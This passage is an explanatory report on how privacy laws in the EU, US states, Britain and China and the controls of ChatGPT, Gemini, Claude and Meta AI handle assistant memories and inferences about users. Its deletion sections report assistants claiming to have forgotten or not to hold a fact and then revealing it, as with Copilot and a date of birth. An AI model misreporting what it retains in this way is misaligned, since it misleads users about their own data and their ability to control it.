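The Commission wanted to amend the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person it describes. This would have made little difference to the company that holds Nadia's account, but it could have freed many recipients of coded profiles from the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition and proposed rules on coded data instead.

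The Commission also proposed to let companies refuse access requests when people "abuse" them for purposes other than protecting their data. The Council of the European Union's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), focused more on bad faith, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. The difference matters to people who use access requests to gather evidence. Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reported a trade union institute's finding that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. If Nadia requested her profile to prepare a case against her employer, a broad definition of abuse could give the company an excuse to refuse.

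The Commission would replace the Article 22 right on automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may let a computer decide. Companies could do so to perform a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi welcomed the Council's early move to drop this new structure in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Parliament's draft report also largely preserves the existing safeguards, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

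The change most likely to affect stored profiles is a new article on AI and legitimate interest. Member states opposed it in April, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but by October they had accepted a version. *AI*, by noyb, the privacy group led by Max Schrems, argues that this version would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful by default, and that its safeguards only repeat existing duties. Rudl describes the change more cautiously, saying it allows AI training under the present rules on legitimate interest, with a right to object.

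They disagree about whether a company would still have to weigh its interests against each person's. The June draft kept that requirement and allowed for laws that explicitly require consent. A proposed exception would cover sensitive data left over in AI systems, but the June draft excluded sensitive data that users give an assistant directly, so the company could not have used the exception to keep the coeliac entry. If noyb is right about the October text, though, the company could keep "is job hunting" without asking Nadia, and she would have to find out about the entry before she could object to it.

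## What rights do people have in the United States and other countries?

If Nadia lived in the United States, her rights over the entry "is job hunting" would depend mainly on her state, because the country has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Federal laws cover particular kinds of data, such as the records of healthcare providers and insurers, banking data, and data that online services collect from children under 13. They usually don't cover a consumer assistant's notes about someone's career, or even about their coeliac disease.

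### How California treats a conclusion

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) took effect in 2020, and voters strengthened it later that year. It protects California residents and covers for-profit companies above a certain size, including any with annual revenue over about $28 million. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer". According to Blanke (2022), the CCPA was the first American statute to name inferences as personal information.

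That wording left companies room to argue that they had produced their conclusions themselves and not collected them from anyone. A member of the state assembly asked the Attorney General to settle the point. Bonta and Lee (2022), in *Opinion No. 20-303*, the Attorney General and a deputy, answered that people have a right to see conclusions a company generates internally. An inference qualifies if it meets two conditions:

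1. The company drew it from information of the kinds listed in the law, such as online activity or employment details. Public records can count as a source too.
2. The company uses it to build a profile, meaning to predict something about the person.

A company that looks up a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel, and then deletes it, has made an inference but hasn't profiled the customer. The inference that Nadia "is job hunting" is different, because the assistant keeps it to treat her as someone who wants to leave her job.

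Much of the argument depends on the word "about." The CCPA lets people see what a business has collected "about" them, which includes more than what it collected from them. Bonta and Lee reasoned that a business "collects" an inference when it creates one. Their opinion doesn't bind courts, but courts normally give such opinions considerable weight.

Companies had warned that disclosing inferences would expose trade secrets, but nobody gave the Attorney General a concrete example. The method that produced an inference such as "is job hunting" might be a trade secret, but the law requires the company to disclose only the inference. If the company claims that the inference itself is a trade secret, it has to explain why and ultimately prove it.

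The right covers information that a company "maintains", so it gives Nadia little access to an implicit user model that disappears after each reply. It may cover a user model that persists in a network's weights. Loomba and Leong contrast saved memories, which the law may treat much like an ordinary database, with the opaque contents of a trained model. But California amended its definition of personal information in 2024 to include information in AI systems that can output it, so an adapter trained on Nadia's chats would probably count.

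### Correcting and deleting the entry

The California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, sets the detailed rules. Under its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a company may refuse to correct an entry if it decides, after considering all the circumstances, that the entry is more likely than not accurate. In the earlier calculation, the system gave Nadia a 65% chance of being the job hunter. On that evidence alone, the company could keep the entry even if her partner was the one looking for work. But her denial is also evidence, and the company must consider any documents she sends.

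Nadia has some extra protection against the false entry "has coeliac disease" because it concerns health. If the company refuses to correct it, she can add a statement of up to 250 words to her record. If the company agrees, it must make sure the entry stays corrected. The regulations give the example of a business that keeps receiving the same wrong information from a data broker. The same principle should apply to a background process that rereads Nadia's chats and repeats its mistake.

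To remove the entry "is job hunting", which is true, Nadia would need the right to delete. Until the end of 2026, that right covers only information that a business collected "from" the consumer. A company can cite the Attorney General's distinction against her, because she never supplied the conclusion that she is job hunting.

A new law, SB 923, widens the right to delete from 1 January 2027. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) presents the change as a way to delete data that companies obtain from third parties, and doesn't mention inferences. But WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the new right as covering information collected "about" the consumer, the same word that brought inferences within the right of access. Nadia should therefore be able to have the entry deleted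 once the law takes effect, although no court has confirmed this yet. The company could still rely on exceptions, including one for internal uses that a customer would reasonably expect.

The right to take the entry to another service is less certain. The current statute requires a machine-readable format for information "obtained from the consumer", which may exclude conclusions the company drew itself. But the regulations let a company answer access requests through a self-service portal only if people can download a portable copy of everything they are entitled to see. A company that used such a portal would have to include the entry "is job hunting" in the download.

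### Sensitive data and advertising

Californians can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, which includes data about health, religion, sexual orientation and union membership, but not an interest in finding another job. The contents of emails and texts also count as sensitive, except when they are addressed to the business that holds them, so a user's messages to a company don't qualify merely because they are private.

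The right to limit applies only when a company handles sensitive data to infer something about a person. The CPPA gives the example of a website where people search for articles about their medical conditions. The site can use the search terms to find articles without offering the right to limit, as long as it draws no conclusions about the searcher. By the same logic, an assistant could answer Nadia's question about a gluten-free cake without offering her that right. If it saved "has coeliac disease" and used the note to sell her something, she could invoke the right. She would have to do so herself, whereas European law would normally require the company to get her explicit consent first.

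California also lets people stop companies from selling their data or "sharing" it. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* explains that "sharing" refers to advertising based on what someone does across many websites. An advertisement that ChatGPT chooses based on Nadia's own chats seems to fall outside this definition, because the information stays with the company she gave it to. The visits that OpenAI's tracking code reports from other sites fit the definition better.

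California's legislature tried to go further in 2026 with a bill to ban the sale of several kinds of sensitive data, such as precise location. The governor vetoed the bill and called the ban "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

### Automated decisions from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, companies that let software make significant decisions about Californians must tell them in advance and explain on request how the system used their data. The companies must also let people opt out or appeal to a human who can change the decision. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but the rules expressly exclude advertising. The explanation need not reveal trade secrets.

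Suppose Nadia's employer bought a score for how likely she was to resign, and its software used the score to deny her a promotion. She could demand an explanation and either opt out or appeal. An exception covers hiring software that assesses only whether an applicant can do the job. But under the regulations, an interest in other employment is not part of "performance at work", so an employer who rejected applicants as likely to leave would struggle to use the exception.

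The rules have a large gap because they apply only if the software replaces human judgement. A decision falls outside them if a manager understands the score, considers other evidence and has real authority to overrule it. California's new SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, adds protection in employment law. According to WilmerHale's summary, the bill barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and restricted behavioural analysis of workers.

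Nadia can sue under the CCPA only after certain data breaches. For other violations, she has to complain to the Attorney General or to CalPrivacy, neither of which represents her personally. But no contract can make her give up her CCPA rights, so they are an American example of the inalienable control that Schwartz favoured over ownership.

### Colorado, Maryland and Utah

Colorado's privacy rules generally require a company to get consent before it makes sensitive inferences, which are conclusions it uses to indicate someone's race or ethnicity, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. For people over 13, it can skip consent only if the purpose would be obvious to them and it deletes the inference within 24 hours, doesn't share it and uses it for nothing else. A momentary assumption that Nadia avoids gluten might meet those conditions, but a saved note about coeliac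 disease would not.

The same rules include inferences in the data people can see, and Colorado's law entitles people to receive that data in a portable format. Nadia could therefore take the inference "is job hunting" to a competitor, which she could not do under the GDPR's right to portability.

Colorado's new law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect on the same day as California's rules and replaces a broader AI act that never came into force. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that it covers even tools that only guide or assist a decision, if they materially influence the outcome. Involving a human manager would therefore not be enough to avoid the law. After an unfavourable decision, people can correct false facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. If Nadia lost a promotion, she could correct her recorded job title but not the 65%.

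Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, limits the data companies collect to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for a product or service the person has requested. Companies may collect sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary, and they may not sell it. An assistant that answers questions about employment contracts doesn't need to know whether Nadia is leaving. The company could reply that she asked for a personalised assistant, and that it hasn't "collected" a conclusion it worked out itself. It is unclear whether Maryland's courts would accept the second argument, but California's Attorney General rejected a similar one.

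Utah has laws on both chatbots and moving data. A 2025 law on mental health chatbots bars companies from using what users type to choose advertisements and, with some exceptions, from selling or sharing it. The law doesn't cover general assistants. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Unlike the CCPA, it lets a child who suffers actual harm sue.

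Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 and effective 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let people move their posts, contacts and interactions to other services. It was written for social networks, so it wouldn't help Nadia move an assistant's profile of her. But it requires services to exchange data through open technical standards, which goes further than offering a one-off download. Legislatures could use the same approach to make AI memories portable.

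### Washington and the states

Congress could override all these state laws, a power called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for proposals for a national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so states could keep enforcing their laws unless Congress acted or a court ruled against them.

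At the end of September 2026, AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation, while Governor Newsom was deciding which of California's latest bills to sign. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan was still advising companies to prepare for the January deadlines in California and Colorado. A company that operates nationwide may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, but people in other states would have no right to demand this.

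### Deleting the model as well as the data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal body in this area, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can't order a company to correct Nadia's profile just because she asks. But if the company breaks its promises about her data, the FTC can demand that it destroy the models it built with that data, a remedy that no state privacy law offers individuals.

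The FTC used this remedy against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The app recognised faces to group photos of the same person. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum told users that it wouldn't use face recognition unless they turned it on, but for most of them it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. It combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses.

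Everalbum settled in 2021. The order required it to delete three things:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without users' express consent
- any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with users' biometric information.

The order went much further than requiring the company to delete a file. A company that erases a person's photos but keeps a model trained on them still profits from having taken them. The order took away that advantage, although the company paid no fine.

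The same principle could apply to an assistant. If a company promised not to train on Nadia's chats and did so anyway, the FTC could seek the deletion of the resulting model. Deleting a large language model could destroy an investment of billions of dollars because of a small fraction of its training data, so a court might well find the remedy disproportionate. Deleting an adapter trained on one person's data would be much easier to justify. The FTC's power also depends heavily on what the company has promised. The inference "is job hunting" would not in itself be deceptive if the privacy policy disclosed that the company drew such conclusions.

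In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to provide information about their products. It asked, among other things, how they used or shared what people said in conversations. Such an order can lead to a case but doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

### The same entry in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, then amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. If Nadia lived in London, she would have much the same rights to see, correct and erase "is job hunting" as in the EU. The Act confirms that a company only has to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search when someone requests their data, but a saved profile is easy to find.

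The larger change is that British employers and other organisations can now let software make significant decisions on most legal grounds, including legitimate interest, unless the decision uses special category data. They must tell the person, let them put their case, and provide a human review if the person asks for one. An employer could therefore use a resignation score to decide promotions automatically, as long as it had a legal ground for using the score and offered those safeguards. A score based on Nadia's supposed coeliac disease would face much tighter limits.

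The right to data portability still excludes conclusions drawn from a person's data, according to guidance from the British regulator. However, the Act lets ministers create "smart data" schemes that require businesses in a chosen sector to pass customers' data to other firms the customers have authorised. Banks already do something similar. Ministers could create a scheme for AI assistants that includes those conclusions.

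### The same entry in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, defines personal information as anything recorded about an identifiable person, apart from anonymised data. That includes an entry such as "is job hunting". The law does not accept a company's legitimate interests as a general legal basis for using personal information, so a company would normally need Nadia's consent or have to show that it needed the entry to fulfil its contract with her.

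She could ask to see and copy the entry, and ask the company to correct it if it was wrong. The company would have to delete the entry once she withdrew her consent or the entry no longer served its purpose. If the company refused, she could sue, whereas Californians generally can't sue over a conclusion. She could also refuse a significant decision made only by a computer, and turn off marketing based on her personal characteristics.

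Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, in effect since March 2022, require services to let users choose or delete their "user tags". These tags describe a user's characteristics, such as "job hunter", and determine what an algorithm recommends. The 2023 rules on generative AI also prohibit providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping users' messages in a form that identifies them.

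Moving the entry to another company would be harder. The PIPL includes a right to transfer data, but regulations that took effect in January 2025 limit it to information that the person agreed to provide or that the company collected under a contract. This probably excludes conclusions drawn about the person. The PIPL also protects people much less from the government than from companies, since state bodies don't have to tell people about the use of their data if doing so would obstruct official duties.

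The table shows what Nadia could do about "is job hunting" in each place, assuming that the law covers the company.

| Place | See it | Correct it | Delete it | Take it to another service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, unless the company proves it is a trade secret | If it is false | Probably, from January 2027 | Yes if the company uses a self-service portal; otherwise uncertain |
| Colorado | Yes | If it is false, but not a prediction or score under the law on automated decisions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, unless this would reveal a trade secret |
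| US federal law | No general right | No general right | Only if the FTC or a court orders it | No general right |
| United Kingdom | Yes | If it is false | If the company has no remaining ground to keep it | No |
| China | Yes | If it is false | If she withdraws consent or the purpose has ended | Probably not |

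## Can users see, correct and erase what is held about them?

Nadia could send the company a formal request under any of these laws, but it would be quicker to look in her assistant's settings for a way to delete "is job hunting". ChatGPT offers several ways, and each deletes data from a different place.

### What ChatGPT's controls do

The memory summary lets users read and correct what ChatGPT remembers about them. OpenAI calls it a high-level view, and it can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that it doesn't display individually. Under some replies, ChatGPT also lists its sources, such as a past chat, a file or an email. If ChatGPT recommended a recruiter, Nadia might be able to trace the recommendation to the chat about her CV. But OpenAI warns that this list may also be incomplete, so Nadia can't use either the summary or the list to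 confirm that ChatGPT has no other record of her job search.

Choosing "Don't mention this again" hides a fact and makes ChatGPT refer to it less often, but doesn't delete the chat or email it came from. "Delete and turn off memory" removes what the summary displays, but keeps all past chats, as does simply turning memory off. If a user turned memory back on a year later, ChatGPT could draw the same conclusions from those chats.

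OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from those chats for deletion within 30 days.

A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but it can still draw on existing ones. To prevent that, the user has to select "Unpersonalized" before starting, because the choice can't be changed once the conversation begins. If she later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and ChatGPT may learn from it.

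### Removing "is job hunting"

Suppose Nadia asked ChatGPT about notice periods in one chat and uploaded her CV to another to shorten it. She has also connected ChatGPT to her Gmail, which contains an email from a recruiter. In a third chat, about a holiday, ChatGPT suggested travelling "between your two jobs". To remove the entry about her changing jobs, she has to clear up to five places.

| Place | What Nadia has to do | What is left if she stops there |
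|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Delete the line | Everything that led ChatGPT to write it |
| Saved memories | Delete the note, if there is one | Chats that mention the job search, and perhaps a log for up to 30 days |
| Chats, including archived ones | Delete all three | Any memory saved from them, the CV and the email |
| Files | Delete the CV | Chats that discuss it |
| Connected apps | Disconnect Gmail | The email in Gmail, and past chats that used it |

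If she misses one chat when deleting them, the system can again conclude that she is job hunting. In the earlier calculation, her two questions together made that 65% likely. Deleting only the CV chat lowers the probability to 54%, and deleting only the chat about notice periods lowers it to 52%. In either case, a job search is still the most likely explanation, even before the system looks at the recruiter's email.

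Asking an assistant to forget a fact may not work. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. In another, Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and replied that it would not retain it, then referred to it again because it was still in the chat. Gemini lets users delete a single prompt, but its later replies in the same conversation still revealed the deleted information. These single examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

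Ohrimenko proposes a stricter rule for deletion. A model writes each reply from a context, meaning the text it receives, which usually includes earlier messages. Any reply written with message m in its context may therefore contain information from m, and so may any later reply written with that reply in its context. The full set to delete is:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that had m in its context

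In one of Ohrimenko's test conversations, the user mentions living in Paris in their first message, and the model repeats it in its first reply. If only those two messages were deleted, a reader could still work out the city from two later replies, so the rule removes all four.

Many chatbots read the whole conversation before each reply. If every reply that drew on a deleted message must also be deleted, deleting the opening message would mean deleting every reply after it. Ohrimenko's prototype, DeLLM, reduces the number of replies that must be deleted by giving the model only the relevant earlier messages and recording which ones were used for each reply. In tests, DeLLM removed most of the targeted information and could still answer questions about the rest.

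For Nadia, the rule would cover the model's remark about travelling between two jobs if the model had read her earlier questions before making it. But the rule works forwards, from a message to whatever the model derived from it. "Is job hunting" is itself derived, so deleting it leaves the two questions in place. Nadia would have to work backwards and delete the causes too, including some she might not recognise as causes. Her only help in finding them is ChatGPT's incomplete list of sources.

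### How much survives deletion

In the audit *FORGETMENOT*, researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal facts, and worked these facts into ordinary conversations with five assistants. They then deleted the chats but left memory on, and compared each assistant's memory page with its answers to specific questions such as "Do you remember my…?" Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

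| Assistant | Facts on the memory page | Facts revealed by specific questions | Specific questions that still revealed a fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 59 | 26.7% |
| Replika | 32 | 40 | 13.4% |
| Claude | 21 | 21 | 0.6% |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 | 0% |

OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers, but in this test a general question revealed only 26 facts, fewer than the memory page showed. A chatbot's denial that it holds a fact can also be wrong. Copilot said it didn't have one user's date of birth, then supplied it in response to a differently worded request that called for it.

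The deletion figures may overstate the problem. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete some of this information, so part of what ChatGPT revealed after 48 hours may have been awaiting deletion. The researchers chose unusual facts to rule out lucky guesses, but that is hard with a question such as whether someone drinks alcohol. They used only free accounts, in June and July 2026. Still, Gemini and Claude revealed almost nothing under the same conditions, so 48 hours can be enough for deleted information to stop appearing.

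According to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), a July 2025 test by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought deleted ones back.

Information in a model's trained weights is harder to remove. Training spreads the influence of each chat across the weights, so software can't find and delete Nadia's job search as it could a saved note. The surest method is to retrain the model without her chats, which is far too expensive to do for one person. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing weights, but sometimes the information can still be recovered. *FORGETMENOT* quotes draft guidance in which the British data protection regulator accepted that correcting or erasing such data might require retraining the model or deleting it altogether.

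### Gemini, Claude and Meta AI

Other assistants have similar controls, but their defaults and gaps differ.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for a new personal account | On | On | On |
| Health, religion and similar subjects | Can enter memory if the user mentions them | Gemini may use them if the user mentions them | Off unless the user allows them |
| One saved chat without memory | No such switch | Can ignore memory, but may still feed it | Yes, if the user chooses before the first message |
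| Effect of deleting a chat | A memory saved from it can remain | Gemini stops using it to personalise replies | Memories made from it remain |

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a memory summary that eligible users can view, edit and delete. The auditors found no such page in the summer. Google may have added it since, or may not have offered it to their accounts. Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses a different period. But human reviewers read some chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals. Google could therefore still have a copy of Nadia's question about notice periods after she deletes hers.

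Connections to Gmail, Photos and other Google services work differently. They are off until the user turns them on (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). The feature isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Britain or Nigeria, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something it found this way to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app. If they do only one, Gemini can still find the information in the remaining chats or the connected app. Nadia could delete the recruiter's email itself, but Gemini might not reflect the change for days.

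With this method, Nadia would have to disconnect her whole inbox to remove one fact about her job search, and she would lose Gemini's help with everything else in it.

Claude comes closest to giving users a list they can manage. It displays everything in memory by topic, and users can edit or delete each topic. They can also pause memory, which keeps the existing entries, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. If users allow sensitive topics and later turn them off, Claude removes the entries it saved about those topics.

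Nadia has less control over a work account. If an employer turns Claude's memory off for the whole organisation, the existing entries stay, and employees can't view or delete them until the employer turns memory back on. Employers can't read these entries in the settings, but they can export employees' incognito chats, which don't appear in the employees' own history. Nadia might choose an incognito chat specifically to keep a question from her employer.

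Meta AI can save details without being asked and displays "Memory updated" when it does, though Meta says that some topics require an explicit instruction. After a user deletes a detail, Meta AI may still refer to it if it came up recently. Meta also personalises the assistant's replies using people's age, gender and activity across its products, so someone who deleted every saved detail could still get answers based on the videos and advertisements they had looked at. The list of saved details may no longer exist, since *FORGETMENOT* reports that Meta AI dropped its long-term memory in mid-2026.

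### When a summary replaces a list

OpenAI's move from separate notes to a summary that ChatGPT rewrites has annoyed some of the people who used memory most. On the company's forum, Deltarune objected in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that the summary brings back outdated information and gives users less control over individual items. Another user in the discussion called saved memories "the database" and the summary "the dashboard", and feared that detailed notes on medication and follow-up dates would be reduced to a line about insomnia and sleeping pills. Others had stored exact instructions for their work and found that ChatGPT now followed only the gist.

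A reply on the forum said the summary was not intended to replace saved memories. But users had noticed that OpenAI now calls the older system "legacy", which usually means a company plans to retire it.

These complaints come from people who cared enough to post, so they don't show how most users feel. OpenAI's own tests also suggest that the new system is much better at keeping facts up to date. But the complaints are right that the change makes it harder to erase something. Nadia could delete "is job hunting" from a list and check that the line had gone. If ChatGPT keeps rewriting a summary instead, the same conclusion could return next week as "is thinking about the next step in her career", and she would have to notice that it meant the same thing.

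Several people in the discussion asked for both a summary for general background and exact entries that ChatGPT is not allowed to rewrite. In *Add per-conversation memory controls for saved ChatGPT chats*, another user asked for a switch like Claude's that would keep one chat out of memory but leave it in the history.

### What does consent amount to?

European law requires consent to be specific and informed, and it is hard to see how consent to an inference could be either. Companies can reply that people agreed to all this when they turned memory on or left it on. But when Nadia accepts memory in January, the company can't tell her that it will conclude in March that she is leaving her job, because she hasn't yet asked about notice periods. It could warn her that it may infer "career plans", but a list of everything a language model might infer would be too broad to make her consent specific.

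Consent works better for data sources than for the conclusions a system draws from them. Nadia can sensibly decide whether to connect her inbox because she knows roughly what is in it, but she can't judge what a system will learn by combining the inbox with her chats.

The company's default also applies to anyone who never opens the settings. Under Anthropic's rules for business customers, Claude's memory starts on for each member in most organisations created since 31 October 2026. In older organisations, it stays off until the member turns it on. Two people with the same views about privacy can start with opposite settings because their employers signed up at different times.

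Google's privacy notice names consent as the legal ground for Gemini's Memory feature in the EU and Britain. Yet in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, Google told users that the setting for remembering past chats was on by default. Unless Google asked for consent separately, it is hard to say that users who never touched the setting agreed to it.

Other people in the user's life have even less say. If Nadia lets Gemini read her inbox, it can read her mother's email about an operation, even though her mother hasn't agreed to this and may never have used Gemini. Google advertises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". To connect Google Photos, the user must turn on face grouping, which sorts pictures of friends and relatives by their faces. In Europe and Britain, Google relies on legitimate interests, rather than consent, as its legal basis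 for processing other people's data, for instance when Gemini summarises an email from a named contact.

This objection has limits. People have always told their friends and doctors about their relatives, and an assistant that could mention nobody except its user would be nearly useless. Helping Nadia answer her mother's email seems acceptable, but keeping a lasting note about the operation is harder to justify, because her mother can't see the note and may not know it exists.

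### Can people correct what they never agreed to?

The best defence of the present system is that users can read an inference they couldn't have predicted when they gave consent, decide whether they mind it, and correct it. Woodward, a Google vice-president, gives the example of a man whose photos include hundreds taken at a golf course. Gemini infers from them that he loves golf, but he goes because he loves his son, who plays. No consent form could have warned him about that mistake, but he can correct it by telling Gemini "I don't like golf".

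People also seem able to judge such conclusions when shown them. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated nearly all the inferences about themselves as either right or wrong, but researchers had laid those inferences out for them. Ordinary users have to know that a memory exists, find the right page, notice the entry and understand how to remove it.

Many users don't get as far as seeing what is held about them. In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant said "I don't know how it works", and another wasn't sure that a memory function existed. Technical knowledge didn't remove the confusion, and even an AI researcher had never used the feature. Similarly, *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports that users in earlier studies of ChatGPT's memory liked being remembered but felt a strain on their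 privacy and had an incomplete picture of what ChatGPT stored. Interviews can't show what share of users is confused. People may have learned more since 2025, but the products have changed several times since then, so that knowledge may be out of date.

Users have little reason to check what is stored, because most entries are added without their asking. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) counted 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and traced only 4.64% to a user's command, close to the 4% that Dash and colleagues had found. In its documentation at the time, OpenAI told users they controlled what ChatGPT remembered.

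Checking also takes effort. A person could read a few dozen saved memories in a few minutes, but a profile that changes after every few chats would need regular checks. The participants in *What should AI forget?* (2026), who had all wanted an AI to forget something, rated the mental effort of managing each memory system they tried and whether they could understand why it had saved something.

Correcting entries after the fact therefore works when the user can see an entry and recognises it as wrong or unwelcome, as in the golf player's case. It works much less well for the false note about coeliac disease, which Nadia may never suspect while the recipes are good. It doesn't help her mother, who has no settings page where she could find the note about her operation. Nadia could delete that note for her, but may want to keep it so that the assistant reminds her to call her mother.

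When Claude saves something on a sensitive topic that the user has allowed, a message appears above the text box. The user sees what Claude concluded while she still remembers what she typed, which makes a mistake easier to spot. *FORGETMENOT* recommends notices that also state the purpose of the entry and how long the company will keep it, and suggests that memory be off by default.

Such notices suit a system that writes one entry at a time during a conversation. ChatGPT's dreaming may produce a conclusion when the user isn't there to read a notice, but OpenAI could list the changes the next time the user opens the app. If "is job hunting" were on that list, Nadia could reject it before it affected a reply or an advertisement, though she would still have to delete the chats it came from to stop it from returning.

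## Can a person keep their own profile and lend it to AI services?

Nadia has to search up to five places in ChatGPT because the company keeps her profile. If she kept it herself, she could give an assistant only the lines it needed. She can already copy much of her profile from one assistant to another. She could also keep it on her phone or laptop, or put it in a personal store that answers services' questions about her one at a time.

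### Copying a profile to another assistant

Anthropic and Google both let people bring memories from a rival's assistant by copying and pasting. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* says the user gives her old assistant a ready-made prompt asking for everything it has stored or learned about her. She pastes the answer into Claude, which picks out the key information and saves it as separate entries that she can review. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says this takes less than a minute.

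Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes the same steps for Gemini. Users can also import whole conversations by downloading them from ChatGPT or Claude and uploading them as a ZIP file. In April 2026, Google did not offer either import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain.

Exporting chats from ChatGPT is fairly easy, but importing a profile is harder. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file that contains the conversations in JSON, a structured text format that other software can process, and a viewer for reading them in a browser. The file can take a week to arrive. According to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, a user can upload her old chats to a new account, but only as reference material for a single conversation. Her memories don't transfer, even between her own accounts. OpenAI's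 help page on memory mentions no import from other assistants, though Nadia could paste her notes into a chat and ask ChatGPT to remember them.

| Assistant | What it accepts from elsewhere | What a user can take out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Memories, as pasted text | Memories, as copied text; chats, as a download |
| Gemini | Memories, as pasted text; chats, as a ZIP file | Memory summary, as copied text; chats, through Google's general download service |
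| ChatGPT | Old chats, as reference for one conversation | Memory summary, as copied text; chats, as a ZIP file |

When a person exports their profile by asking their old assistant for it, the export is only as complete as the assistant's answer. In the *FORGETMENOT* audit, ChatGPT left out much of what it held when asked a general question. Anthropic's much more thorough prompt lists the subjects to cover, forbids summarising and asks the assistant to confirm that nothing is missing, though a chatbot can be wrong about what it holds.

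The prompt also calls for the date and content of each memory but not the evidence behind it. Claude would therefore receive "Has coeliac disease" without the cake request that would expose the mistake. Nadia could delete the line before pasting, which is the main advantage of moving a profile as text. However, Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, so her preference for one-page CVs is more likely to be kept than her taste in food.

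Moving the data to a new service also creates a second copy. The old service keeps the original until Nadia deletes it, and the new one handles its copy under its own rules. Google, for example, saves imported chats in the user's activity and uses them to train its models.

### Keeping it on a phone or laptop

Apple's assistant features process what they can on the user's device. If a request needs a larger model, the device sends it to Apple's servers through Private Cloud Compute. Apple says this system uses the data only to answer the request and that Apple can't read the content. Axios calls on-device processing the most private option among the companies it compared, but notes that it can limit how much of a person's history Apple keeps and uses for personalisation.

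The protection stops when the user sends a request to an outside service. If Nadia asks her phone to shorten her CV and chooses to pass the job to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the CV, and Apple's design does not limit what OpenAI does with it.

The same problem affects people who keep their own notes. Early in 2025, a developer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly gave Claude Code access to a folder of text files on a laptop. The files stayed on the laptop, but Claude Code has to send whatever it reads to a model on a server. A profile stored on a person's own computer therefore stays private only if the model that reads it also runs there.

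Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) acknowledges that most current memory systems send personal information to outside models to summarise, filter and search it. It proposes training small models to do this work locally, with ordinary software handling the parts that follow fixed rules. A larger outside model would see sensitive material only with the user's explicit permission. Brookings' *Context maxxing* (2026) makes a related case for open-source AI that users control, although it says researchers still have to test whether this helps people think independently.

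### Solid and the Human Context Protocol

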